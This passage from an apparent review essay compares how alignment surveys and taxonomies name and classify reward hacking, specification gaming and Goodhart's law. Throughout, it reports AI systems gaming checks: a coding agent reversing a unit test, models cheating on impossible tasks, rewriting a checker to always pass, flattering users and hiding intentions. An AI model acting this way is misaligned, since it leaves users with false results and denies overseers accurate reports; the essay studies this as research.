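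The Uber case fits its category only loosely. Amodei and colleagues meant actions a learning system tries in order to learn their effects, and nothing suggests the car was doing this when it hit the woman. The five headings also have no place for managers who failed to check on drivers. Systemic safety doesn't fully solve this, since its two research problems are about building more machine-learning tools. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same objection to current work, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology, and that claims about a component mean little without its context of use.

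Defenders can reply that translation made the concern testable. When Leike and colleagues ran two learning algorithms in their gridworlds, both learned to collect the visible reward well but failed the specification tests. The failures were expected, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling such problems, but they gave other researchers a baseline to improve on. Amodei and colleagues had suggested "trip wires", plausible loopholes that designers leave open and watch. The impossible programming tests of Zhong and colleagues work similarly, and they produced cheating rates for specific commercial models, which a discussion of superintelligence could not have provided.

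The reply is convincing for side effects and reward hacking, which even simple agents can exhibit. It is much weaker for an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this when discussing trip wires, warning that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while still taking less obvious harmful actions.

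## Broad surveys of alignment research

The problem overviews set out what researchers should work on next, while surveys review past work and so have to deal with the vocabulary of everyone they cover. Three broad surveys have covered reward hacking, and they treat it very differently.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects references on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for researchers new to the field and AI researchers outside it. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to cover the whole of alignment in *AI Alignment*, a survey of nearly 60 pages later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Anwar and colleagues say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey,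 but they give background and related work for every challenge, over about 100 pages, so many readers will use it as a survey anyway.

### How a survey joins papers, and how it can fail

Everitt and colleagues worked largely from research agendas published by organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and they inferred the agendas of three university groups from recent papers. Their diagram links corresponding problems across these agendas. This approach works well for groups that publish agendas, but researchers in evolutionary computation don't. The survey covers their literature only by referring readers to Lehman and colleagues, a paper then about two months old, for more examples like the boat.

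A survey can put papers with different vocabularies under one heading. Everitt and colleagues use "corrigibility" for the question of whether an agent will cooperate when people try to correct it, and they use the term to connect MIRI's "error-tolerant design" with DeepMind's work on safe interruptibility. Anwar and colleagues do something similar for the robot that breaks a vase. They explain that instructions in ordinary language leave out much of what the speaker wants, especially what should stay unchanged, and connect this with Paul Grice's 1975 work in the philosophy of language, the frame problem (an old puzzle in AI about what an action leaves unchanged) and negative side effects in reinforcement learning.

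A heading can also misdescribe the work under it. Ji and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as deliberately misleading human supervisors, and they count one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, about digital organisms that stopped reproducing during tests, as an early case. Their reference will help someone who studies deception in language models find an evolutionary case, but the organisms' behaviour came from mutation and selection, not from deliberation about a supervisor.

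Stating that two terms are synonyms takes the least space but is easy to get wrong. In a footnote, Ji and colleagues call reward hacking "a kind of specification gaming", which makes it the narrower term. Two pages later they write "specification gaming (or reward hacking)", as if the terms were synonyms.

Finally, a survey's bibliography leads readers to papers they wouldn't have found by keyword. Small errors can make it unreliable, particularly for anyone counting citations. Ji and colleagues cite DeepMind's post on specification gaming as "Victoria et al.", using Victoria Krakovna's first name, but cite "Krakovna (2020)" for more examples, so searching the text for her surname would find only the second citation. A survey can also draw citations away from the papers it lists, as McMahan and McFarland found in other fields.

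### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Everitt and colleagues describe the boat and call its failure "reward gaming", the name Everitt had helped introduce in the gridworlds paper about six months earlier. Their text never uses "reward hacking", although they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* several times. They place reward gaming under "value specification", MIRI's term for getting an AGI to work towards the right goals.

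Everitt and colleagues discuss tampering separately, as "reward corruption". An agent might hijack its reward signal, or influence the data that trains its reward function to make high reward easier to get. Everitt, Krakovna and others had found in 2017 that the incentive to do this shrinks drastically if the agent can cross-check reward data from several sources. But tampering also appears under "reliability", in a discussion of agents that modify a correctly specified reward function. A reader who looked under only one heading would miss some of the proposed remedies.

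The 2018 survey has no entry for goal misgeneralization, a term introduced in 2022. Its closest passage is on distributional shift, where Everitt and colleagues warn that a reward function learned entirely before deployment may not suit situations the agent meets much later. That problem is still a fault in the reward function, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though its reward function was correct.

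Ji and colleagues give both failures much more prominence. They write that most alignment failures fall under reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, and treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They also admit that the two main categories can be hard to tell apart, giving the example of a language model trained to be harmless, honest and helpful that sometimes gives harmful answers in great detail. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred. If such answers would get a low reward, the model seems to have learned the wrong goal. If the people labelling its training answers tended to reward detail, a harmful answer might earn a high score, which would make it reward hacking.

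Anwar and colleagues mention both failures in one sentence, as ways in which an agent that keeps learning after deployment could end up with misaligned goals. For goal misgeneralization they cite the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, and Lauro Langosco is also one of the survey's 42 authors. Neither failure has its own heading, and the likely places to look are misleading. A summary table lists reward hacking among the behaviours that goal-directedness may cause, but the section on goal-directedness doesn't mention it. The section called "Finetuning Misgeneralizes in Unpredictable Ways" is mostly about training that fails to carry over to, for example, less common languages or encoded text, and has little to do with goals.

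| | Everitt and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the boat's kind of failure | Reward gaming | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| Where it appears | Under value specification | As one of two main kinds of failure | In passing, under risks from agents |
| Goal misgeneralization | No name for it yet | The other main kind of failure | In the same sentence as reward hacking |
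| New scheme | Seven clusters of problems, mostly with existing names | An alignment cycle and four principles | 18 challenges in three categories |

All three surveys cite informal writing, unlike the 2021 overview *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, whose references include no forum posts. Everitt and colleagues list two of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts, a page from Arbital, three of Christiano's blog posts and two pages from Gwern Branwen's website. They give web addresses, so readers know where to look for more of this writing. Ji and colleagues cite forum writers such as Ajeya Cotra on situational awareness and Richard Ngo on gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Anwar and colleagues take their definition of alignment from a 2018 essay by Christiano.

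### Forward and backward alignment

Ji and colleagues divide alignment work into two halves that form a cycle. "Forward alignment" is training a system to meet a set of requirements. It covers learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, which means keeping the system aligned when conditions change. "Backward alignment" is checking whether the system meets the requirements, and revising them if necessary. It covers assurance, such as safety tests and interpretability, and governance, such as regulation and audits. Backward alignment takes place before, during and after training.

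The coding agent that reversed a unit test can illustrate the cycle. Its developers train it on feedback about its code, which is forward alignment. Evaluators then give it impossible tasks and catch it editing the tests, which is backward alignment. The developers add a requirement that the agent report faulty tests, and train it again.

Ji and colleagues relate their scheme to the older division between outer and inner alignment. Learning from feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. They wanted to replace the older pair because people understood it in different ways and critics such as Alex Turner thought it created unnecessary difficulties. This correspondence helps readers of the older papers, but assurance and governance have no counterpart in the older pair.

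They also propose four principles that an aligned system should satisfy, abbreviated to RICE:

- **Robustness** means working reliably in varied conditions and under attack.
- **Interpretability** means that people can understand the system's reasoning.
- **Controllability** means that people can direct the system and intervene.
- **Ethicality** means respecting society's norms and values.

The last principle brings in work on fairness and bias, including well-known AI ethics studies that the problem overviews mostly left out. "Robustness" gains another meaning beyond those it had in 2016 and 2021. Ji and colleagues also use it to cover whether the system's objective stays correct, so it overlaps with goal misgeneralization.

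At least one later paper, *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the scheme. It proposes keeping a learned reward separate from the model it trains, so that different institutions can inspect and reuse it. The paper describes this as changing backward alignment from passive evaluation into an engineering practice, and presents its "Alignment Flywheel" as a way to put RICE's technical objectives into operation. A reader who didn't know the terms "backward alignment" and "RICE" would have trouble following the argument.

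Other papers show a weaker influence or none. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats specification gaming as another name for the problem behind reward hacking, and reward tampering as a special case. Ji and colleagues use the terms similarly, but this usage could equally have come from the earlier papers that both surveys draw on. The 2025 survey follows a model's life from data through training to deployment, so the categories of forward and backward alignment are of little use in it. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) still discusses its subject under "inner alignment", but it appeared three months after the first version of Ji and colleagues' survey, which was probably too soon for the new terms to have spread.

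Some papers cite the survey only in passing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, cite "Ji et al., 2025", probably the survey's journal version, as one of three sources for the term "deceptive alignment". They then divide alignment in a completely different way. A citation count would treat this paper the same as the one that builds on RICE. Four papers are too few to establish how common each kind of use is, but they show that finding out would require reading the citing passages.

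The other two surveys introduced fewer terms that other researchers could adopt. Everitt and colleagues took most of their headings from existing agendas. Many of Anwar and colleagues' headings are whole sentences, such as "Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks", which are unlikely to become names for research areas.

### A survey of reward hacking alone

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from a language-technology group at Fudan University, covers a single problem in much greater depth. It uses "reward hacking" for many behaviours that other researchers have studied under separate names. The behaviours include needlessly long answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), invented reasoning and tampering with software tests.

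The central idea is the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Suppose a model gives output y to prompt x. What developers really want, r*(x, y), depends on a large set of features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. They can't measure all of these, so they use an evaluator that gives a score e(x, y) = C(z; x, y). C compresses the features, discarding information, so some very different outputs get the same score. For example, a program that checks only the final answer might give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one.

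Wang and colleagues argue that three forces produce reward hacking. "Objective compression" creates blind spots. "Optimization amplification" leads the model to exploit them, because a fake result is often easier to produce than a real one. "Evaluator–policy co-adaptation" can preserve the blind spots when developers update the model and its evaluator together, since each may adjust to the other's faults.

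The hypothesis covers three methods of training that are usually the subject of separate papers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. A variant uses an AI judge in place of people, and a third method uses automatic checks such as unit tests. In RLHF, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

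where r is the reward model's score and the second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this training. A smaller β lets the model search further for high scores, including in places where the reward model is unreliable. Automatic checks look safer because they are objective, but Wang and colleagues point out that they usually test the answer and ignore how the model reached it.

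They sort the results into four levels, according to what the model exploits.

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to earn high scores | Long or flattering answers |
| Representation | Shortcuts that look the same as real reasoning | An invented explanation for a guessed answer |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge or reward model | Hiding errors from an AI judge |
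| Environment | Tests, logs, tools or cameras | Rewriting a unit test |

The environment level covers the coding agent that reversed a test, the evolved program that deleted its target files, and the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. The boat is harder to place. It fits the feature level best, because hitting targets usually goes with racing well, but Wang and colleagues designed the levels for large models and discuss the feature level in terms of wording and images.

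They define the "proxy gap" as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r̃ is the proxy reward, and describe various hacks as ways of exploiting it. This formula needs some care, because if a proxy scored every answer exactly ten points too high, the gap would be −10 everywhere but the best answer would still come first. Their definition of misspecification avoids this problem because it depends on whether the proxy ranks outputs in the same order as the true objective.

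They also call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimization under these limits, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Compression explains why loopholes exist, but how often a model uses them depends on other things, such as the kind of task. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 took shortcuts far more often on large software projects than on self-contained puzzles.

The survey is less reliable on terminology. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as "synonymous or closely related", without indicating which are synonyms. Goal misgeneralization is clearly not a synonym for the others, since Shah and colleagues reserve the term for failures that occur despite a correct specification. In CoinRun, for example, the proxy reward r̃ equalled the true reward r*, so compression of the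 objective did not contribute to the agent's failure.

Other recent papers distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing and calls goal misgeneralization a closely connected failure that occurs "despite correct training feedback". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as two bodies of work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes even specification gaming from reward hacking, using the first term for the general failure and the second for a related phenomenon that emphasises exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation.

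Wang and colleagues therefore bring together more kinds of behaviour than any of the broad surveys, but they also add a lot of vocabulary. Besides the hypothesis, its three forces, the proxy gap and the four levels, they introduce "survivor features" for surface traits, such as length, that still affect the score after compression. Sycophancy researchers who adopted the scheme would have a clear link to work on test tampering, but anyone who only wanted to know what reward hacking is would have about ten new terms to learn.

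### One word for several aims

A deeper problem is that the word "alignment" in the titles of these surveys has several meanings. Jha and colleagues argue that anyone who uses it has to say what is being aligned and what it should be aligned with. They describe three common answers. Under "Task Reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under "Social Judiciousness", which concerns systems in their social setting, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends such as discrimination. "Takeover Avoidance" is about future systems that might pursue goals of their own against human interests. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on takeover avoidance, and other researchers then adopted it for different purposes.

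Jha and colleagues claim that these aims can conflict in practice. Making a language model invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, which benefits society. But someone worried about an AI takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of the world would also be better at scheming against its overseers. Similarly, training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive could please users but also teach the model to hide its intentions.

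They concede that some work serves several aims, such as removing harmful material from training data. Their examples of conflict are plausible, but they don't measure how often conflicts occur. They suggest testing whether methods that reduce invented facts also increase abilities relevant to deception. The argument shows that a single definition can hide real disagreements, but until someone runs such tests, it's unclear how much they matter for everyday research.

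Jha and colleagues also call Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying safety and ethics research premature, because the aims behind the two literatures may be in tension. This is a fair objection to merging research programmes. But they describe Roytburg and Miller's result as homophily in citations, when it concerns co-authorship. This error matters because they use the result to support separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment work. If the two groups already read each other less than they should, separate reviewers could make this worse.

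Most words have several related meanings, which is usually harmless, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI researchers and companies often benefit from using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense. Readers take "alignment" to mean moral harmony between machines and people, while the technical work may only have fitted a model to recorded preferences. If someone objects, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", and it doesn't require anyone to intend deception, because institutions reward the ambiguity anyway.

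This describes marketing better than it describes these surveys, whose definitions readers can inspect. Anwar and colleagues define an aligned system as one that is trying to behave as its developer intends. They explain that such alignment could make a system more dangerous, if that is what the developer wants, and that it doesn't settle conflicts between developers and everyone else. A system that faithfully helps a malicious developer is aligned by their definition, but could be badly misaligned by Jha and colleagues' definition of Social Judiciousness.

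A defender of surveys can reply that they can teach readers about rival meanings of "alignment" without having to choose between them. Ji and colleagues state that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. They quote several versions of the problem and note that "human" could mean one person or all of humanity. They also cite Iason Gabriel's distinction between following someone's instructions, acting on the wishes behind them, and acting on the preferences their behaviour reveals. Anwar and colleagues choose a definition for their own use, but include a section on whether "value alignment" is the right framework.

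The reply works for definitions, but a survey's structure can also hide a conflict that its text mentions. A table in Ji and colleagues' survey shows which of the RICE principles each method serves, with filled circles for primary objectives and empty circles for secondary ones. RLHF gets filled circles for controllability and ethicality, yet the survey also reports a study in which RLHF strengthened language models' tendency to suggest seeking power. The table has no symbol for a method that works against a principle, so a reader who relied on it would see only the benefits.

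A third symbol would fix that table. A bibliography could use the two questions that Jha and colleagues ask as extra columns, recording what each paper tries to align and with what. The same list could then include research on biased hiring tools and research on deceptive alignment without implying that they share a goal.

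## New classifications and tables that map old ones onto each other

Adding columns to a bibliography doesn't change the terms each paper uses. But researchers who reorganise a subject usually rename parts of it, and how much extra work this makes for readers depends on how they do it.

A replacement taxonomy renames known problems. In 2021, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues listed reward hacking as "proxy gaming", so readers who knew only the older term had to recognise the problem from its description.

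Dividing a name means keeping it for the whole subject and giving each part a new name. Readers can still find the subject, but they have to learn the parts, and older papers that use only the general name are still not sorted by part.

A crosswalk is a table that maps the names in one scheme onto those in another. It requires the least effort from readers, who can look up the name they know and read across. Building the table takes more work, because two names rarely cover exactly the same cases and every new scheme needs another column.

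### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The best-known classification in this literature is Manheim and Garrabrant's, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a "regulator" who wants to achieve a goal G but can only make decisions using a proxy M, and describe four ways in which optimizing M can break its relationship with G.

In regressional Goodhart, M equals G plus random noise, so choosing the highest M selects for high noise as well as high G. Suppose M is a test score and G is ability. If ability and noise are independent and normally distributed, and ability has twice the variance of noise, then candidates who score 9 points above average will be, on average, only 6 points above average in ability. Choosing high scorers still raises average ability, but by less than it raises average scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid this.

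Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Someone who used its readings to predict damage would underestimate it in the worst storms.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's action changes the relationship. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many there that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly.

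Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals, such as the people in the Delhi story who bred cobras to collect the bounty.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide three of the four variants further, making about nine kinds in all, and warn that the variants often occur together. Which variant applies can also depend on the observer's point of view. In one of their examples, a teacher changing pupils' grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an agent whom someone else is judging by those grades. The same difficulty arises with AI systems, because one person may regard a system as a designer's tool and another may regard it as an agent.

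### How later work used the variants

The most substantial use is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports experiments on optimizing against a proxy reward model, with a separate "gold" model representing true quality. Its example of causal Goodhart is answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then makes answers longer but no better. In the experiments, this would look much like regressional Goodhart. Distinguishing adversarial Goodhart from the other types was useful because it identified a limit on the findings. The researchers expected no adversarial effects because their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

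Other uses are less substantial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone, and suggests correcting for it with Bayesian statistics. It compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data, which is harder to anticipate. Garrabrant co-wrote it, so it is weak evidence that the terms had spread. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four variants, then introduces reward hacking as "a related issue" without saying which variant it belongs to. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, proposed sorting Krakovna's list of examples into the four variants, which would be a good test of whether people agree on the boundaries.

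Definitions can also change as people reuse them. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the Goodhart variants to coding agents. Their regressional example is an agent that is told to "make it fast" and writes fast but unmaintainable code, because speed and good engineering go together only under moderate pressure. This sounds more like extremal Goodhart under the 2018 definitions. They classify tests that pass without checking anything as extremal and tests that pass without the work that normally makes code correct as causal, but the same test could easily fit both descriptions.

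Belenky and colleagues also say that the 11 exploit categories in Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents cheating on command-line tasks, map onto the Goodhart variants, but they give the mapping for only four. "Hollow implementation" and "output spoofing" are extremal, "structural extraction" (reading the checking program to find the expected answers) is adversarial, and "constraint loophole" is causal. They leave labelling the individual cases to future work.

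Meanwhile, others have divided Goodhart's law differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, cite the four variants but classify outcomes by severity. They consider only cases where the proxy M exceeds some threshold m, and ask what happens to the goal as m rises:

- **No Goodhart:** the proxy and the goal stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum.
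- **Benign:** the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls towards its minimum.

The categories in this scheme don't correspond one-to-one with those in the older one. The test-score example is both regressional and benign, since ability keeps rising with the pass mark. If extreme errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, the example would still be regressional but weak instead of benign. A table mapping the two schemes onto each other would therefore have to list "regressional" in at least two rows.

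The new terms also vary between sources. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for cases where the goal produces extreme values more readily than the error does. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of earlier results puts the clearest such case under "no Goodhart". Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents another typology as a comprehensive account of causes. A newcomer who searches for types of Goodhart's law will now find at least three answers.

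### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues faced the same problem on a much larger scale in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They compare it to what psychologists call "jingle jangle fallacies", in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. "Privacy", for instance, can mean protection from a model leaking personal details in its training data or protection from government surveillance. The March 2026 version of the repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

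The team's searches found 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and the team screened 7,945, stopping when the rest no longer seemed worth reading. This process and some early expert advice yielded 43 documents, and later recommendations added 31. Five people copied the risks into a spreadsheet, recording each category's name, description and page number and keeping the original wording as far as possible.

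Three people then coded the risks against two taxonomies. Each risk had one coder, who discussed it with the others when necessary. The coders relied on what the document said and tried not to guess what its writers had meant.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to risks from several AI systems interacting.

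The team adapted both taxonomies from earlier ones. For causes, they started with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways AI could become dangerous. For domains, they started with Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. They coded risks until some didn't fit, revised the categories and tried again. Many safety failures didn't fit well into Weidinger's six areas, so the team added a seventh domain for them.

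According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to the original document's title and authors, with quotations and page numbers, so a reader can trace an entry back to its source. The team could place 86 percent of the risks in the Causal Taxonomy and 87 percent in the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague or didn't describe a risk. One framework, for example, had listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

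The repository therefore both maps old classifications onto each other and adds a new one. It keeps the old names and their sources, but it connects frameworks only through its new categories. If entries from two frameworks are in the same subdomain, a reader learns that they are related, but not whether they mean the same thing or one includes the other.

The AI Risk Repository is of limited use for classifying reward hacking. Its subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", lists both reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as sources of misaligned behaviour. The 74 documents it draws on include the surveys by Everitt, Ji and Anwar and their respective colleagues, so some of the older vocabulary is represented. But the team excluded documents that cover only one category of risk, which rules out specialised classifications of reward hacking.

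The scheme also has smaller problems. A risk can belong to several domains, but the coders assigned each risk only to its most relevant category, so people browsing the others will miss it. The March 2026 paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the website reverses them, so it is safer to cite subdomains by name than by number.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people outside the team would put new risks in the same categories. But their mapping of 74 frameworks is useful for finding gaps that proposing another framework would not have revealed. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 3 percent of frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems.

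### A synonym turned into a subtype

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on evaluator stress tests, divides reward hacking into six categories: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimization, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. They say earlier work had established the categories, and that their own contribution was to build detectors for them and test the detectors on a large scale. As in the later version, they use "specification gaming" both as a synonym for reward hacking and as the name of one kind of it.

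Several categories overlap. "Modifying reward calculation code", an example of reward tampering, resembles "direct reward signal modification", an example of wireheading. Proxy optimization (pursuing a measure that is poorly correlated with the true objective) is also hard to separate from specification gaming, and the boat is an example of both.

The detectors have the same problem. The specification gaming detector looks for unusual ratios between the proxy reward and the true reward, and the proxy optimization detector looks for a fall in the correlation between them. An agent like the boat could easily trigger both. To label 13,091 training episodes that experts hadn't examined, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. That makes sense if the detectors pick up different symptoms of one problem, but if the categories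 are separate kinds of behaviour, the rule would miss an agent that displayed only one or two. Because these labels came from the detectors themselves, Shihab and colleagues calculated accuracy only on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled.

Someone who knows "specification gaming" as the name for the whole phenomenon could badly misread such a study, mistaking the frequency of one category out of six for the total. The paper could have avoided this by giving the category a new name, such as "literal satisfaction", and mentioning the synonym only once.

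*RH-Detect* (2026) is closer to a table that maps old reward hacking classifications onto each other. It combines parts of eleven public datasets under six new top-level categories, but keeps the meanings of the original labels and records where each case came from, so readers who disagree with the new categories can still use the old ones.

Some schemes are far more detailed. *SpecBench* (2026) describes TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records of agent behaviour in 54 categories, with fewer than ten records per category on average. This detail may help people who build detectors, but few others are likely to learn 54 new names.

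### Where the boat and the coding agent belong

The two running examples give different results under these schemes. Shihab and colleagues classified the circling boat themselves. The other entries are based on the published definitions, and another reader might reasonably fill in some of them differently.

| Scheme | Circling boat | Coding agent that reversed a test | Disagreement or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
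| Manheim and Garrabrant | Extremal or adversarial | Adversarial | Depends on whether the boat counts as an agent |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | No answer | No answer | One case can't show a trend |
| Shihab and colleagues | Specification gaming | Reward tampering, if a unit test counts as a reward | Proxy optimization also fits the boat |
| *RH-Detect* | No clear answer | Test modification | Separates this from reward tampering |
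| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reward hacking in training | Specification gaming in deployment | Training may also have caused the second |
| Dharna and colleagues | Flawed reward | Environment with too few constraints | The boundary is fuzzy |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Subdomain 7.1, before deployment | Subdomain 7.1, timing unclear | Same domain for both |

The two sources disagree most clearly about the edited test. Shihab and colleagues define reward tampering to include direct manipulation of how the reward is computed, which would cover editing the test if passing it earned the reward. *RH-Detect* puts modifying tests in a separate subcategory and reserves "reward tampering" for changes to the mechanism that computes the reward or checks the answer. In one of its examples, a model replaces a puzzle's checking function with one that always reports success. Reversing a test so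 that faulty code passes has nearly the same effect, though it belongs in the other subcategory. A researcher who added up cases of "reward tampering" from both sources would therefore be counting different things.

The repository puts both examples in the same subdomain, which is enough for a company checking whether it has considered this sort of risk at all, but wouldn't help an engineer decide what to fix. Dharna and colleagues' distinction is more useful for that, because a flawed reward generally needs a new reward, while a loophole in the environment usually needs a bug fix or a new constraint. The boat's designers could have given points for progress around the course, and the coding agent's evaluators could have prevented it from writing to the test file.

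### How experts ranked a standard taxonomy

Some researchers want to settle such disagreements with a standard taxonomy. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks such a taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. The taxonomy would define terms such as "AI security", "control" and "alignment", and explain how they relate.

The ranking began with five interviews, which helped to produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and two researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. The formula was:

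cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" counts the new project, which shares the credit equally with the existing ones. Each taxonomy project that starts therefore lowers the estimated value of the next.

The taxonomy scored 0.51, the tenth highest of 68 projects. It is ninth in the printed list because a higher-scoring project on auditing appeared only in the separate list of the most important projects.

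The project's score, and so its exact rank, also depends heavily on one person's rating. Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 can raise the average a lot. The published average of 15.20 and standard deviation of 28.62 fit only one set of ratings from a group of this size: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have dropped to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, well outside the top ten. The ranking does still show that most raters thought the project fairly worthwhile.

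The top-ranked project, with a score of 2.29, was a hub for security tools and guidance. Its average importance was only 8.75, so it ranked first because it needed less effort, had fewer competitors, or both. The agenda recommends building it with simple tags and collections, putting "findability over formal taxonomy". The experts' ratings thus gave a much higher score to making things easier to find than to agreeing on what to call them, but the panel was small, so this is only a rough guide.

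### When a new classification helps

A new classification is most useful when its categories lead people to do different things, as Manheim and Garrabrant's variants often do. A statistician can correct for regressional error, but that correction won't stop an agent from editing the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi's categories could help someone decide how strongly they can safely optimize a proxy, if they have enough data to estimate how often extreme errors occur.

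People also need to apply the categories consistently. Before publishing a scheme, its designers could give a few researchers from different fields 30 cases, including borderline ones such as the edited test, and see how often they agree. Shihab and colleagues report strong agreement among their three experts, but the experts seem to have been judging whether an episode involved reward hacking, which is easier than choosing among six overlapping kinds.

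The scheme should state how each new category relates to the older names, using a few fixed labels such as "same as", "broader than", "narrower than" and "overlaps with". Filling in these labels would probably have exposed the contradiction over specification gaming in the six-category scheme. Readers can check these judgments if the scheme also gives the original wording and page numbers, as the repository does.

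*AI Security Priorities* warns that standardising too early can suppress useful differences, and recommends recording rival definitions where people disagree about substance. The dispute over whether a coding agent can "reward hack" outside training is partly about substance, since some researchers care about what caused the behaviour and others about how it affects users.

A table that maps classifications onto each other needs someone to maintain it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in one release. Slattery and colleagues review new documents twice a year and promise to say so on the website if they stop. A research group that can't make a similar commitment would probably help readers more by adding missing synonyms to a glossary that someone already maintains.

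## What happened to the names for reward hacking

Example lists, wikis, problem overviews, surveys and new classifications have all covered reward hacking, so their combined effect should be easiest to see in the names for it. In 2026, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are both in common use, often in the same paragraph. People who write about them cite many of the same works but still disagree about how the two terms relate and whether either fits a language model that cheats on a user's task.

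### One paper, two titles

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Their paper is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* on arXiv and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* in the NeurIPS proceedings, though the abstract in the proceedings still defines "reward hacking". A copy of the conference PDF has "reward_gaming" in its file name and "Reward Hacking" at the top of its first page.

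The definition compares two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that an agent following it can expect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable if no switch does this.

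One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
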